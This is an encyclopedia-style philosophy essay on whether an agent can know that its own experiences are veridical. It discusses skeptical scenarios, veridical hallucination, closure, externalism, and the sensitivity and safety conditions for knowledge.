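# Whether an Agent Can Know That Its Own Mental States Are Veridical

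## Veridical states, matches and skeptical scenarios

A mental state is veridical when the world is as the state represents it. Someone who seems to see a red cup on a table is in a veridical state if a red cup is there, and in a non-veridical one if the cup is white or the table is bare. Philosophers have long asked how such states could give anyone knowledge of the world, since a person who was badly wrong could be in the same state. René Descartes gave this worry its best-known form in the seventeenth century, when he imagined a demon bent on deceiving him. A narrower question within this problem is whether an agent can know that a state it is in is veridical. To know this, the agent seems to need some ground for treating the scenarios in which it would be wrong as more remote than those in which it would be right.

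### What a state represents

To say that an experience represents something is to say that it has a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes two everyday uses of the word. The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, while the contents of a newspaper are the information its stories convey. Most philosophers who write about the content of an experience use the word in the newspaper sense. When the agent looks at the cup, the content of her experience is roughly that a red cup of a certain shape is in a certain place in front of her.

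In *The Contents of Visual Experience*, Siegel treats the content of an experience as the condition under which the experience is accurate, just as the content of a belief is the condition under which the belief is true. A map is accurate or inaccurate of some stretch of land, and an experience is, in the simplest case, accurate or inaccurate of the situation in which the person has it. Hopes are different, because the content of a hope that winter will end soon may turn out false without the hope itself being a mistake.

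Accuracy can also be partial. In one of Siegel's examples, a person seems to see a red cube in front of her and a blue ball to the left, but the ball is black. Her experience represents the ball's location correctly and its color incorrectly, so it is partly accurate but inaccurate overall. On this account, an incomplete experience can still be veridical, such as an experience of the cup that leaves out a crack on its far side.

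Some philosophers deny that experiences are accurate or inaccurate at all. Charles Travis, one of several whom the Stanford entry discusses, imagines a dinner guest who sees Sid and Pia touch hands and takes them to be having an affair. The guest may be wrong, but Travis holds that the error lies in how she takes the scene, and that her experience merely presents it to her. A thing can mislead without being inaccurate. For example, a car in the driveway may lead someone to think that the neighbor is home, but the car is not inaccurate. However, people readily judge experiences themselves to be accurate or inaccurate. If a red fish seen in an unnoticed mirror looks to be in front of the viewer when it is behind her, most would say that her experience gets the fish's location wrong. The dispute matters less to the question of knowledge than it may seem, because a follower of Travis can ask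 that question about the judgment "that is a red cup" instead of the experience.

### Matches and skeptical scenarios

The agent can have the same experience in scenarios where the world around her differs. A match is a scenario in which she has the experience and a red cup stands where one seems to stand. A skeptical scenario is one in which she has the same experience and cannot tell it from a match, but the world is not as the experience represents it.

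David Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, adapts an idea of Jaakko Hintikka's and treats the content of a visual experience as a set of possibilities, each consisting of a whole world and an individual located in it. The individual is included because the agent's experience concerns what is in front of *her*, so a red cup in another house would not make it accurate. Let C be the set of possibilities in which things are as the experience represents them, and let E be the set in which the agent has that experience. Matches are the members of E that are also in C, and skeptical scenarios are the members of E that are not. However closely the agent attends to her experience, it is hard to see how learning that she is in E could alone establish that she is also in C.

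Skeptical scenarios differ in how much they take away. Three will do for the cup.

In the first, the cup is white but looks red because a red lamp that the agent has not noticed is shining on it. She is wrong about the color but right about nearly everything else, including that there is a cup. She could discover her mistake by carrying the cup to the window.

In the second scenario, she is vividly dreaming of sitting at a table with a red cup on it. There is no table or cup in front of her, and carrying the cup to a window in the dream would not show her whether it is real. But she has a waking life, and much of what she believes about the world remains true, such as that there are cups and that she owns a red one.

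The third is the brain in a vat. The agent has never had a body. Her brain floats in a tank, and a machine stimulates it to produce exactly the experiences she would have had in an ordinary life. If this has gone on since she first had experiences, then the machine also produced every experience she has ever relied on to check the others.

In *In Defence of Closure*, Pritchard (2022) distinguishes local error-possibilities from global ones by their reach. His local case comes from Fred Dretske. A visitor to a zoo sees what looks like a zebra, but could not tell it by sight from a cleverly disguised mule. She can still draw on what she knows about zoos, for instance that such a fraud would be expensive and soon exposed. The possibility of a disguised mule does not call that knowledge into question, but the vat scenario does, because whatever she might cite about zoos, or about the present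 state of brain surgery, came to her through experiences that the vat would also have produced. The red lamp is a local case. The dream falls somewhere between, depending on how much of her memory she may still trust.

The wording "the same experience" is open to dispute. Brogaard describes a view called metaphysical disjunctivism, on which seeing and hallucinating are fundamentally different kinds of state, even when the person cannot tell them apart. A metaphysical disjunctivist would object that the agent who sees a cup and the agent in the vat do not share a state at all. To keep the definitions neutral, "the same state" must mean only that the agent could not tell the two apart from her own point of view.

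Philosophers also disagree about whether the lifelong vat is a skeptical scenario. According to veridicalism, a person's beliefs in ordinary objects are typically true even in a global scenario, so the demon's victim is right that there are tables. If veridicalism is right, the lifelong vat is not a skeptical scenario for the belief that there is a cup. In *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, Avnur argues that the view is an inadequate answer to the skeptic because it leaves people knowing nothing substantively more about the external world than they would without it.

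### When a match is luck

A match requires only that the world be as the experience represents it, regardless of what caused the experience. Suppose a drug makes the agent hallucinate a red cup on the table, and by chance a red cup of the same shape and shade is standing in that spot. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination. Siegel describes it as veridical in a weak sense, and reserves "strongly veridical" for an experience that is accurate of something the person actually sees. A match need only be veridical in the weak sense, so the drugged agent is in one.

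Lewis tried to identify what is missing, though he was analyzing sight rather than knowledge. He worked from cases like the drugged agent's. In one, a wizard casts a spell on a viewer who is facing him, causing a random hallucination that happens to be of a wizard casting a spell. In another, a blind man wears a light meter that switches on electrodes in his brain whenever the scene before him is bright enough. The electrodes always give him an experience of the same landscape, and he happens to be facing a landscape that matches it. In both cases the scene causes an experience that fits it, but the man does not see the scene.

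Lewis denies that a strange causal route is what keeps a hallucination that matches the scene from counting as sight, because a prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and a set of electrodes would work by a route just as strange and would still let a blind person see. The rarity of the match doesn't explain it either. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might make contact only once and give real sight that once, and a run of lucky hallucinations could in principle last for years without being sight.

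According to Lewis, the drugged agent's experience does not depend on the scene in front of her. If the cup had been blue, a person with working eyes would have had an experience of a blue cup, but the drugged agent would still have seemed to see a red one, as she would have if the table had been bare. He calls the fit between her experience and the world "a lucky accident". His positive condition has two parts. First, there must be a large class of alternative scenes, each of which would cause an experience that closely fits it. Second, the class must divide into many groups such that scenes from different groups would cause different experiences. He needs the second part because every pitch-dark scene causes the same experience, which fits them all, so a person in the dark cannot tell one such scene from another.

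Lewis accepts a counterintuitive consequence of drawing the line this way: a viewer whose eyes are healthy and working normally may still not see. In one such case, a censor stands by, ready to force exactly the viewer's present experience on her if the scene changes. The scene stays the same, so the censor does nothing. Lewis says that she still does not see, because she cannot tell one scene from another by looking, and he counts the case as another veridical hallucination.

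This kind of luck prevents knowledge as well as sight. The drugged agent correctly believes that there is a red cup in front of her, and she may have reasoned from her experience as well as anyone could. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge, and hers looks like an example. *Gettier for Justification* (2014) uses veridical hallucinations to argue for a stronger claim: a person who has her evidence only by luck is not even justified in what she believes. Whether or not that is right, few would say that the drugged agent knows about the cup. So even if an agent is in a match, it does not follow that she knows she is.

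### Three things the agent may know

There are three pieces of knowledge in the neighborhood, and they are easy to run together:

1. that the cup is red;
2. that she is having this experience, as of a red cup;
3. that the experience is veridical.

Claim 2 is about her own mind, and it is true throughout E, in the match and in the vat alike. Skeptical scenarios therefore do not threaten it in the way they threaten the others. Descartes relied on something close to this when he held that he could be certain he was thinking even if an evil genius controlled his thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self Knowledge* recounts. An experience may be able to support claim 2 even if it has no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) compares pain, which can arguably justify a person in believing that she is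 in pain whether or not it represents anything. (Beliefs about one's own mind can go wrong in other ways, which matters once the state in question is itself about the agent's mind.)

Claim 1 is about a cup. It could be true even if nobody were in the room, and a small child could know it without having the idea of an experience.

Claim 3, the subject of everything that follows, is about the relation between the experience and the world. It differs from claim 1 because the cup may be red while the experience puts it in the wrong place, as can happen with a mirror. Even when the experience is only about the color, so that claims 1 and 3 have the same truth value in every scenario in E, knowing claim 3 requires something different of the agent. She has to be right about the cup to know claim 1, but to know claim 3 she has to think about her own state and be right about how it relates to the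 cup. Looking harder at the cup does not obviously help with that.

How claims 1 and 3 depend on each other is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* sets out a skeptical argument with the premise that people's perceptual beliefs are not justified unless they have a good reason to think appearances veridical. On that premise, the agent is justified in believing claim 1 only if she has support for claim 3. Someone who rejects the premise can allow that the agent knows the cup is red even if she has never settled whether her experience is veridical. The same entry notes that the premise could be about appearances in general or only a particular one. Claim 3 is only about the experience she is having now, so she could know it while granting that her visual experiences are often inaccurate.

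### Closure and externalism

Closure is the principle that someone who knows one thing, and competently deduces a second thing from it, thereby knows the second. Pritchard adds that she must keep her knowledge of the first while she reasons. Simpler versions that don't require deduction fail because every truth entails every theorem of logic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* notes, and nobody knows all of those theorems. If the agent knows that the cup is red, closure lets her come to know, by deduction, that it is not a white cup under a red lamp. A skeptic argues in reverse that because the agent does not know that there is no red lamp, she does not know that the cup is red. A version for several premises would take her from claims 1 and 2, together with what her experience represents, to claim 3. That version is more open to doubt because small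 risks of error add up across premises, though the total risk is small with so few premises.

Externalism about knowledge is the view that facts the agent cannot detect by reflection can help make her belief knowledge. An externalist might say that the agent knows the cup is red because her eyes are reliable in ordinary light, even if she could give no argument that they are. Oliveira, in *Externalism About Knowledge*, contrasts this with internalism, which requires some assurance available from the agent's own point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives one example in favor of externalism and one against it. Chicken-sexers reliably sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it, and some philosophers say that they know which are which. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a perfectly reliable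 clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, and who comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected his readers to deny that Norman's belief is justified, and he took this to count against externalism. Some externalists answer that the belief is justified, and others that Norman can know where the President is without justification.

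## The three-premise argument

An agent who seems to see a red cup could be having the same experience while looking at a white cup under a red lamp, dreaming vividly, or existing as a brain in a vat. If she still knows that her experience is veridical, something must entitle her to set those scenarios aside. The following argument for what that must be is a reconstruction, not any one author's wording.

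1. An agent knows that a state is veridical only if she can discount the skeptical scenarios for that state.
2. Nothing she has to go on excludes those scenarios, because philosophers build them to preserve everything she has to go on.
3. If nothing she has to go on excludes a scenario, she can discount it only if there are grounds for ranking it as more remote than the matches.

Therefore, she knows that the state is veridical only if there are grounds for ranking its skeptical scenarios as more remote than its matches.

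To discount a scenario is to properly set it aside when deciding what one knows, even though one's evidence does not rule it out. Ignoring a scenario out of haste or lack of imagination does not by itself count as discounting it.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true as well. Suppose that the agent does know that her experience of the cup is veridical, and pick any skeptical scenario, such as the red lamp. By premise 1, she can discount it. By premise 2, nothing she has to go on excludes it. It follows from premise 3 that there are grounds for ranking it as more remote than the matches, and the same reasoning works for any other skeptical scenario. (Strictly, premise 1 should let her exclude a scenario instead of discounting it. Premise 2 then removes that option.)

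The argument does not require the agent to discount every scenario on the same grounds. She might discount the red lamp because of what she knows about the bulbs in her kitchen, and the vat for a different reason. The argument also does not require a single ranking of all the scenarios, though a single ranking would be simpler.

### The case for each premise

An agent might admit that she cannot properly set aside the possibility of the red lamp, but insist that she knows her experience has the cup's color right. These two statements clash, because if she must still consider the lamp, the cup may be white and her experience of its color may be wrong. Premise 1 generalizes from such clashes.

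Premise 1 does not require the agent to *know* that each skeptical scenario is false. Smith's *Underdetermination and Closure* describes the theory of relevant alternatives, on which knowing a proposition requires ruling out only the relevant propositions that conflict with it. A supporter of that theory may say that the agent need not rule out the vat scenario because it is irrelevant. This is consistent with premise 1, since treating the scenario as irrelevant is a way of discounting it, but it leaves open what makes the scenario irrelevant.

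Premise 1 is also harder to reject when the claim is that an experience is veridical than when it is about the cup. Dretske's zoo visitor can judge that the animal is a zebra without having any view about disguised mules. But an agent who judges that her experience is veridical has in effect judged that she is in none of its skeptical scenarios, since those are all the ways she could have the experience and be wrong. Even if she hasn't thought of each one, she can't claim that they are irrelevant.

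The case for premise 2 depends on what the agent has to go on. Smith counts her perceptual seemings and apparent memories, and is willing to add her beliefs, desires and any other present mental states that she could be in whether or not the world fits them. Any such state that she cites against a skeptical scenario can be built into the scenario. For example, if she remembers buying white bulbs, the scenario can include someone replacing one of them while she is out, without changing her memory.

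She can get more evidence, for instance by carrying the cup to the window, so premise 2 applies only to her present situation. That evidence may make the premise false for local scenarios, but not for the lifelong vat, where the machine could produce the result of any check. Some philosophers reject premise 2 because they think seeing the cup gives her evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, namely the fact that she sees it.

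As for premise 3, suppose that nothing makes the red lamp more remote than an ordinary morning with a red cup. The agent sets the lamp aside and concludes that her experience is veridical, but she could just as well have set the ordinary morning aside and concluded that the cup is white. If neither choice is better, then hers is arbitrary and so not a proper way of deciding what she knows. Something must therefore distinguish the scenario she drops from the one she keeps. Premise 3 does not specify what it is. Philosophers have proposed distance from the actual world, improbability, weakness as an explanation, and abnormality.

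### What a skeptic has to add

The three premises set a condition for knowledge but do not imply that anyone fails to meet it. A skeptical conclusion requires a fourth claim, that there are no grounds for ranking the skeptical scenarios as more remote than the matches. Together with the three premises, this no-grounds claim implies that the agent does not know that her experience is veridical, and the same would hold for anyone else's experience of the world.

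The essay *We Can Know* states a blunt version of the no-grounds claim before rejecting it. On this version, people have no evidence at all, conclusive or otherwise, that they are not brains in vats, because scientists stimulating a brain could produce any experience as easily as the external world could.

The published argument most similar to the whole three-premise argument is the skeptical argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the epistemology of perception. It has two separate premises: the Metaevidential Principle, which demands a good reason to think appearances veridical, and the No-Good-Reason Claim, that people have no such reason. The entry supports the second premise on the ground that appearances can be checked only by means of other appearances, which is circular. Its conclusion is about whether perceptual beliefs such as "the cup is red" are justified,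 while the three-premise argument is about knowing that the experience is veridical. The entry's argument also concerns only reasons that a person *has*, while "grounds" in premise 3 could also cover facts that she has never considered.

Philosophers more often discuss two other skeptical arguments, and Smith sets out both with the hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat. The closure-based argument is the skeptic's reversal of closure, with the vat in place of the red lamp: because the agent cannot know that she is not a brain in a vat, she does not know that the cup is red. (The vat hypothesis must include that there is no cup, or she could not deduce its falsehood from the cup's being red.)

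The three-premise argument does not rely on closure. Someone who thinks that the agent can know about the cup without being able to know that she is not in a vat can still accept all three premises. A remark in Pryor (2000), *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, brings out another difference. Closure covers only scenarios that conflict with what a person claims to know, and dreaming does not conflict with there being a red cup on the table. So closure cannot explain why dreams seem to threaten the agent's knowledge of the cup. In the three-premise argument, a dream is a skeptical scenario like any other if there is no cup in front of the dreamer. If the dream happens to be right about the cup, it is a match, and the argument does not require the agent to discount it. That may be a gap, since dreaming something true is not enough to know it. But the argument gives only a necessary condition for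 knowledge, so there can be others.

The underdetermination-based argument is closer to the three-premise argument. On this argument, the agent needs rational support that favors "the cup is red" over the vat hypothesis in order to know that the cup is red, and she has none. If the grounds in premise 3 have to be reasons that the agent possesses, then requiring favoring support is almost the same as requiring grounds, and denying that she has such support is almost the same as the no-grounds claim.

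A natural reason to think that the agent has no support favoring "the cup is red" over the vat hypothesis is that her experiences are consistent with both. Smith generalizes this into a principle he calls U0: if Y conflicts with X but is consistent with one's experiences, then one has no rational support that favors X over Y. Suppose U0 is true and the agent has support favoring "the cup is red" over everything that conflicts with it. Then everything that conflicts with it must be inconsistent with her experiences. But that would mean her experiences entail that the cup is red, and they don't. The same argument applies to any other claim about the world outside her mind, so U0 leads to skepticism even without the vat hypothesis.

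A skeptic might adopt a narrower principle that applies only if Y *entails* the agent's experiences, as the vat hypothesis does when it specifies them. Smith shows that this principle has the same consequence as the original. Any Y that conflicts with X and is merely consistent with the agent's experiences can be expanded to include a full description of them. The expanded Y still conflicts with X and now entails her experiences, so the narrower principle applies. She could therefore have support favoring X over all its rivals only if her experiences entailed X.

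Smith also offers a counterexample to both principles. Someone throws a fair six-sided die, and it lands just out of her view. Her experiences are consistent with its having landed on six and with its having landed on another number. Yet she has rational support that favors its having landed on a number from one to five over its having landed on six.

So premise 2 does not lead to the no-grounds claim. There may be grounds for ranking a scenario as more remote even if the agent's evidence does not exclude it. Pritchard accepts that support can favor a proposition without entailing it, but he thinks no such support is available against a global scenario like the vat, because a brain in a vat would believe it had the same background evidence. Smith replies that the skeptical conclusion would then need U0 or the narrower principle after all, though he doesn't rule out a better argument.

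A better one might come from Pryor's paper. He considers a skeptic who assumes only that you either don't know that a demon isn't deceiving you or know it partly because of things you know by perception. On that assumption, if perception could give the agent knowledge only when she *already* knew that no demon was deceiving her, she could never gain knowledge by perception. This argument uses neither of Smith's principles. The problem is that all the agent's evidence against the demon depends on the experiences in question, unlike her evidence about the die. Pryor mentions several philosophers who think that some evidence against the demon does not depend on them. Some hold that there is a general presumption that the senses are working reliably. Others think it unlikely, before any experience, that a dream or a demon would produce experiences as orderly as ours, and still others appeal to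 a God who would not permit constant deception. Pryor finds none of these views fully convincing, and he replies to the skeptic by denying that such prior knowledge is necessary.

Smith's die therefore answers one defense of the no-grounds claim well, but it does not show what the grounds against the vat are. The grounds are easy to name for the die, since five faces fall under one hypothesis and one under the other. Smith thinks a non-skeptic need not say what makes evidence favor one hypothesis over another. That may be right as a reply to a skeptic, but anyone who wants to know how the agent could discount the vat still needs an answer. Few who take up the question doubt that there are cups. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Skepticism*, philosophers who discuss skeptical arguments today are usually suggesting that some theory of knowledge or reasons has a flaw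 that needs fixing.

### Which scenarios raise a serious doubt

In *Skeptical Success*, Cross imagines a textbook writer trying to invent new skeptical scenarios. The writer suggests that you may have no hands, that you may not even believe you have hands, and that you may have hands but be right about it only by luck. None of these suggestions is disturbing. Yet the hypothesis that you have no hands is at least as probable as the hypothesis that you are the handless victim of a demon, because it is true whenever the demon hypothesis is. Cross concludes that something other than probability makes a scenario disturbing.

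Cross thinks the failed scenarios lack a back story. On his account, a scenario succeeds if and only if it both entails that a person does not know something she takes herself to know and explains how she takes herself to know it even though she doesn't. "Success" here means only that the scenario produces a strong and stubborn intuition of ignorance. He leaves open whether the intuition is right.

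In one of Cross's examples, you leave some ice in the sun and an hour later believe that it has melted. The hypothesis that it has not melted is feeble, because it does nothing to explain why you think it has. It is consistent with someone having put the ice back in the freezer and called you to complain. The hypothesis becomes disturbing if it adds that the ice failed to melt purely by chance, without anyone noticing and without leaving you any sign. Cross thinks that people hesitate to say they know this expanded hypothesis is false, though they readily say they know the ice has melted.

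His account fits well with premise 2. In most cases where the cup is not red, the agent would have seen a white or blue cup, and her experience rules those cases out. In the remaining cases, something such as a lamp keeps her experience the same. By supplying the lamp, the back story shows her how she could be having this very experience and be wrong. But a back story must explain the experience she is actually having. The hypothesis that she is a brain in a vat that seems to be climbing a mountain does not make her doubt that the cup is red, because she seems to be looking at a cup.

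In *Skeptical Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, May reaches a similar conclusion about ethics, arguing that the vat and the demon are genuine skeptical scenarios but that moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, is not one on its own. We should expect this on Cross's account, since nihilism alone does not explain why people are so sure that torture is wrong.

However, what counts as an explanation depends on what a person already believes. When Cross's paranoid reader is told that her car may not be where she parked it, she imagines thieves and borrowers and soon doubts that she knows where it is. A more dogmatic reader says that people always ask before they move her car. If the two are parked in the same street and have the same evidence, it would be strange if a livelier imagination meant that one had to discount a theft the other could ignore. Cross explains well why people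 feel a demand to discount some scenarios and not others, but that does not settle which scenarios they do have to discount.

Peter Kung argues that the most radical skeptical thought experiments do not raise a legitimate doubt. The agent can picture a brain in a tank with wires attached to it, but she only stipulates that the brain is hers and that the wires are producing exactly her present experience. Stipulating something is no evidence that it is possible. *Scepticism and Possibilities* uses a related idea against the underdetermination argument. Seeing a cup supports the claim that there is a cup there, and therefore also the claim that there could be one. No experience could support the possibility of a skeptical scenario in this way. If imagination and intuition can't support it either, then her sensory evidence favors the claim that there is a cup over the skeptical scenario.

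These proposals would give the agent some grounds for rejecting the brain-in-a-vat scenario, but they depend on a strict view of how people know what is possible. Pryor, who is not a skeptic, grants at the outset that all of a person's present experiences could be false. The proposals also don't address local scenarios, such as being misled by red lighting, which are certainly possible because red lamps exist.

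Local scenarios can also be more pressing than global ones because, as Smith observes, there is often a way to investigate a local hypothesis. Smith adds that it may then be awkward to insist that someone who hasn't investigated it knows it to be false. The agent could walk to the window to check but hasn't, whereas she has no comparable way to check whether she is in a vat.

In *When a Skeptical Hypothesis Is Live*, Frances (2005) makes a traditional skeptical argument using hypotheses that scientists and philosophers often think are true. If an agent must be able to neutralize such a hypothesis in order to know something, and she can't, then she doesn't know it. Frances concludes that people familiar with these hypotheses don't know that fire engines are red, or even that they believe fire engines are red, while people who have never encountered philosophy or cognitive science do know these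 things. If he is right, an agent can lose the ability to discount a scenario just by learning what experts think.

### Ranking the scenarios

Premise 3 compares skeptical scenarios with "the matches", but matches can be strange too. The drugged agent's lucky hallucination is a match, and most people would consider it more far-fetched than a red lamp in a kitchen. So we cannot discount the lamp on the grounds that it is more remote than *every* match. It is enough that the closest scenarios are all matches.

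This idea can be stated as a general schema. As before, E contains the scenarios in which the agent has her experience, and C those in which it is accurate. Let *r* be a ranking that gives every scenario in E a number, higher for more remote scenarios, and let *t* be a threshold. Then:

> The agent knows that her state is veridical only if every scenario *w* in E with *r*(*w*) ≤ *t* is also in C.

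Suppose the scenarios have these invented ranks: an ordinary morning with a red cup is at 0, the red lamp at 4, the lucky hallucination at 5, the dream at 6 and the vat at 9. If *t* is 3, only the ordinary morning is within the threshold, so the agent meets the condition. If her housemate is a photographer who often leaves a red lamp on in the kitchen, the lamp scenario might rank at 1, and she would fail the condition even on a morning when the lamp is off and the cup is red. The drugged agent also fails, because the scenario in which the drug produces the same hallucination above a bare table is hardly more remote than her actual one. That seems right, since she was correct by luck.

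The argument depends on how scenarios are assigned their numbers, and the schema fixes neither those numbers nor the threshold *t*. If *t* were so high that every scenario in E fell inside it, the agent could know that her experience was veridical only if her evidence excluded all error. If *t* let in only the actual scenario, a lucky hallucination would meet the condition for knowledge. And if the ranking does not guarantee that the actual scenario is inside the threshold, an agent could meet the condition while her experience was wrong, so truth would have to be a separate requirement.

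Any proposed ranking should place the lamp, dream and vat scenarios outside the threshold in ordinary circumstances. If it leaves any of them inside, its proponent should say which and accept the resulting loss of knowledge. But the ranking should not place every skeptical scenario outside in every case, because the drugged agent and the photographer's housemate would then count as having knowledge too.

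The second test is relevance. A defender of the ranking must explain why remoteness in the proposed sense bears on what the agent knows, because even if the ranking places scenarios in the right order, it could do so for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If scenarios were ranked by how much the agent would dislike being in them, the vat would be far away and an ordinary breakfast very near, but her dislike of the vat does not help her know that she isn't in it. Smith's die shows that even a respectable ranking can have trouble with this test. A six is less probable than some other number, and it is reasonable to expect some other number, but few people would say that the thrower *knows* it was not a six.

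The last test is about access, meaning whether the agent must be able to tell when a ranking places the vat outside the threshold. That depends on what "grounds" means in premise 3.

### Facts or reasons

"Grounds" for a ranking can mean the facts that make it correct. If remoteness is distance from the actual world and the agent's world has no vats, then in this sense there are grounds for ranking the vat scenario as remote, even if she has never thought about vats. "Grounds" can also mean reasons the agent herself has, such as her knowledge that the kitchen bulbs are white.

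If facts are enough, premise 3 is hard to deny, since it amounts to little more than the requirement that discounting be correct and not arbitrary. But the no-grounds claim becomes very hard to establish. A skeptic would have to show that nothing about the world makes the vat more remote than an ordinary morning. The fact that the two would seem the same to the agent doesn't show this, because they may differ in ways she cannot detect.

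If grounds have to be reasons that the agent possesses, the no-grounds claim has a serious argument behind it, since every reason she could give against the vat seems to depend on experiences that the vat would also have produced. But premise 3 then becomes a strong claim, and externalists will deny it. They may say that a chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male without having any reason to reject the possibility that her hunches are worthless. *We Can Know* also denies premise 3, arguing that the vat argument misplaces the burden of proof by assuming that a person needs positive evidence against skeptical scenarios before she can be justified in believing in the real world.

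If a skeptic accepts premise 3 because discounting must not be arbitrary, but accepts the no-grounds claim because the agent has no independent reasons, the skeptic is using "grounds" in two senses. The skeptical conclusion then does not follow. To repair the argument, the skeptic must either show that knowledge requires reasons the agent possesses or find something wrong with the facts.

The first repair may not have to cover all knowledge. Smith reports Pritchard's reply to externalists who dismiss the underdetermination argument on the ground that some knowledge has no rational basis. A skeptic can restrict the argument to *rationally grounded* knowledge, and their objection no longer applies. It is much harder to accept that nobody's knowledge of the world has reasons behind it than to accept that the chicken-sexer knows without reasons. The same restriction works for the three-premise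 argument, and it suits the agent who wonders whether her experience is veridical, because she is already thinking about how her state relates to the world and may well want reasons.

An agent can have either the facts or the reasons without the other. BonJour's clairvoyant Norman has the facts without the reasons. For the opposite case, suppose that the photographer moved in last night while the agent was asleep. The agent still has excellent reasons to think that a red lamp in her kitchen is a remote possibility, but it no longer is. Someone who denies that either Norman or the agent has knowledge will want grounds of both kinds.

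## Remoteness as distance from the actual world

On one view, a scenario is remote if it differs greatly from the actual world. The agent could easily have taken a blue cup from the cupboard instead of the red one, but for her to have been a brain in a vat, almost everything about her life would have had to be different, and someone would have had to build a machine that nobody knows how to build. Philosophers call a complete way things could have been a possible world, and they rank worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. On this view, *r* in the schema for knowing that a state is veridical measures how far a scenario is from the agent's actual situation.

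This ordering is familiar from work on conditionals such as "if the cup had fallen, it would have broken". Roughly, that sentence is true if the cup breaks in the closest worlds in which it falls. Distant worlds where it falls and bounces, perhaps because cups there are made of rubber, don't affect whether the sentence is true. Philosophers have used the ordering to define two conditions for knowledge, sensitivity and safety, which lead to opposite answers about whether the agent can know that her experience is veridical.

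### Sensitivity

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of a 1981 book, proposes that a person knows p only if she would not believe p if p were false. Philosophers now call this condition sensitivity. The agent's belief that the cup is red is sensitive because, if the cup were not red, she would have taken a white or blue one and seen its colour. It doesn't matter that she would be fooled in a vat, because the closest worlds in which the cup is not red contain no vats. The drugged agent, who hallucinates a red cup where one happens to stand, fails the condition because she would have believed the cup was red even if it had been blue.

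Nozick also requires that the person would believe p if p were true. He adds this condition to handle the case of a man floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is in a tank. The man's belief is sensitive, because he wouldn't hold it if he weren't in a tank. But the operators could just as well have made him believe that he wasn't in one, so Nozick denies that the man knows he is. Nozick says that a belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth.

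Both conditions must also hold fixed the method the person uses to form her belief. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, recalls Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine, and she would believe them. She still knows he is well, because if he were ill, looking at him would not lead her to believe he was well.

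The claim that the agent's experience of the cup is veridical is false only in skeptical scenarios, where she has that experience but the world does not fit it. The closest such world may be the one with the red lamp, but the argument is the same for any of them. If her belief that the experience is veridical rests only on the experience, she will hold that belief there too, so the belief is not sensitive.

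Making error rarer would not help her meet the sensitivity condition. Even if the only red lamp in the world were in a locked museum, meeting it would still depend on what she would believe if that lamp were shining on her cup. In terms of the schema, sensitivity sets the threshold *t* at the rank of the nearest skeptical scenario, however high that is, so there is always a skeptical scenario within the threshold.

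She could pass if she relied on something else. Suppose that her housemate always shouts a warning when he turns on his red lamp, and that she trusts the color of the cup partly because she has heard no warning. If the lamp is the nearest source of error, her belief is now sensitive. But the vat would reproduce the silence too, so this does not help her to know that she isn't in one. Jonathan Vogel argued against sensitivity theories because they don't allow for this sort of reflective knowledge, and Salerno, in *Truth-tracking and the Problem of Reflective Knowledge*, calls his case strong.

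### What it costs to give up closure

If sensitivity is necessary for knowledge, closure fails. The agent can know that the cup is red and that she is having an experience as of a red cup, and deduce that the experience has the color right, without knowing that it does. Dretske's zoo visitor faces the same problem when she deduces from a single premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001) explains why. If the animal were not a zebra, the cage would be empty or hold an aardvark, and she would notice. If it were a disguised mule, she would not notice. So she knows that it is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a disguised mule.

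Nozick and Dretske both accept this result and use it to block the closure-based skeptical argument. In their view, the agent can know about the cup without knowing that she isn't a brain in a vat.

*Ignorance and knowledge* presents two objections by John Hawthorne to Nozick's and Dretske's accounts. Both accounts allow that someone who knows a proposition can also know any proposition she recognizes as equivalent to it. "The cup is red" is equivalent to "the cup is red, and it is not a white cup that looks red", so an agent who knows the first can also know the second. But on these accounts, she can know this conjunction without being in a position to know its second half on its own. Hawthorne's other objection assumes that people should assert only what they know. On these accounts, an agent who followed that rule would say that the cup is red and agree that it follows that the cup is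 not a white one under a red lamp, but refuse to assert that conclusion.

These consequences are hard to accept, and a theorist might accept them to avoid skepticism only if no less drastic response works. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* develops a version of sensitivity that applies to the person's reasons rather than her belief, requiring that those reasons would not obtain if the belief were untrue, and argues that this version preserves closure. It is not obvious how this would help with the claim that an experience is veridical. If the agent's only reason is the experience, she would still have that reason if the experience were misleading.

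### Safety

We can instead ask whether the agent could easily have been wrong while believing as she does. Her belief is safe if it is true in all the close worlds in which she forms it in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions of this condition, each from one of its main defenders. In Ernest Sosa's version, if she were to believe p, p would be true. Timothy Williamson says that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Duncan Pritchard, whose version comes from an analysis of luck, allows a few false beliefs in nearby worlds but none in the very closest. A person is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses her by a centimeter than if it misses by a meter, because the world in which it hits her is closer.

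Sosa's conditional is not equivalent to sensitivity, though it looks like sensitivity turned around. David Lewis's example shows why. Suppose Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away only to avoid her. It is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone, since he would have come as soon as he heard she wasn't there.

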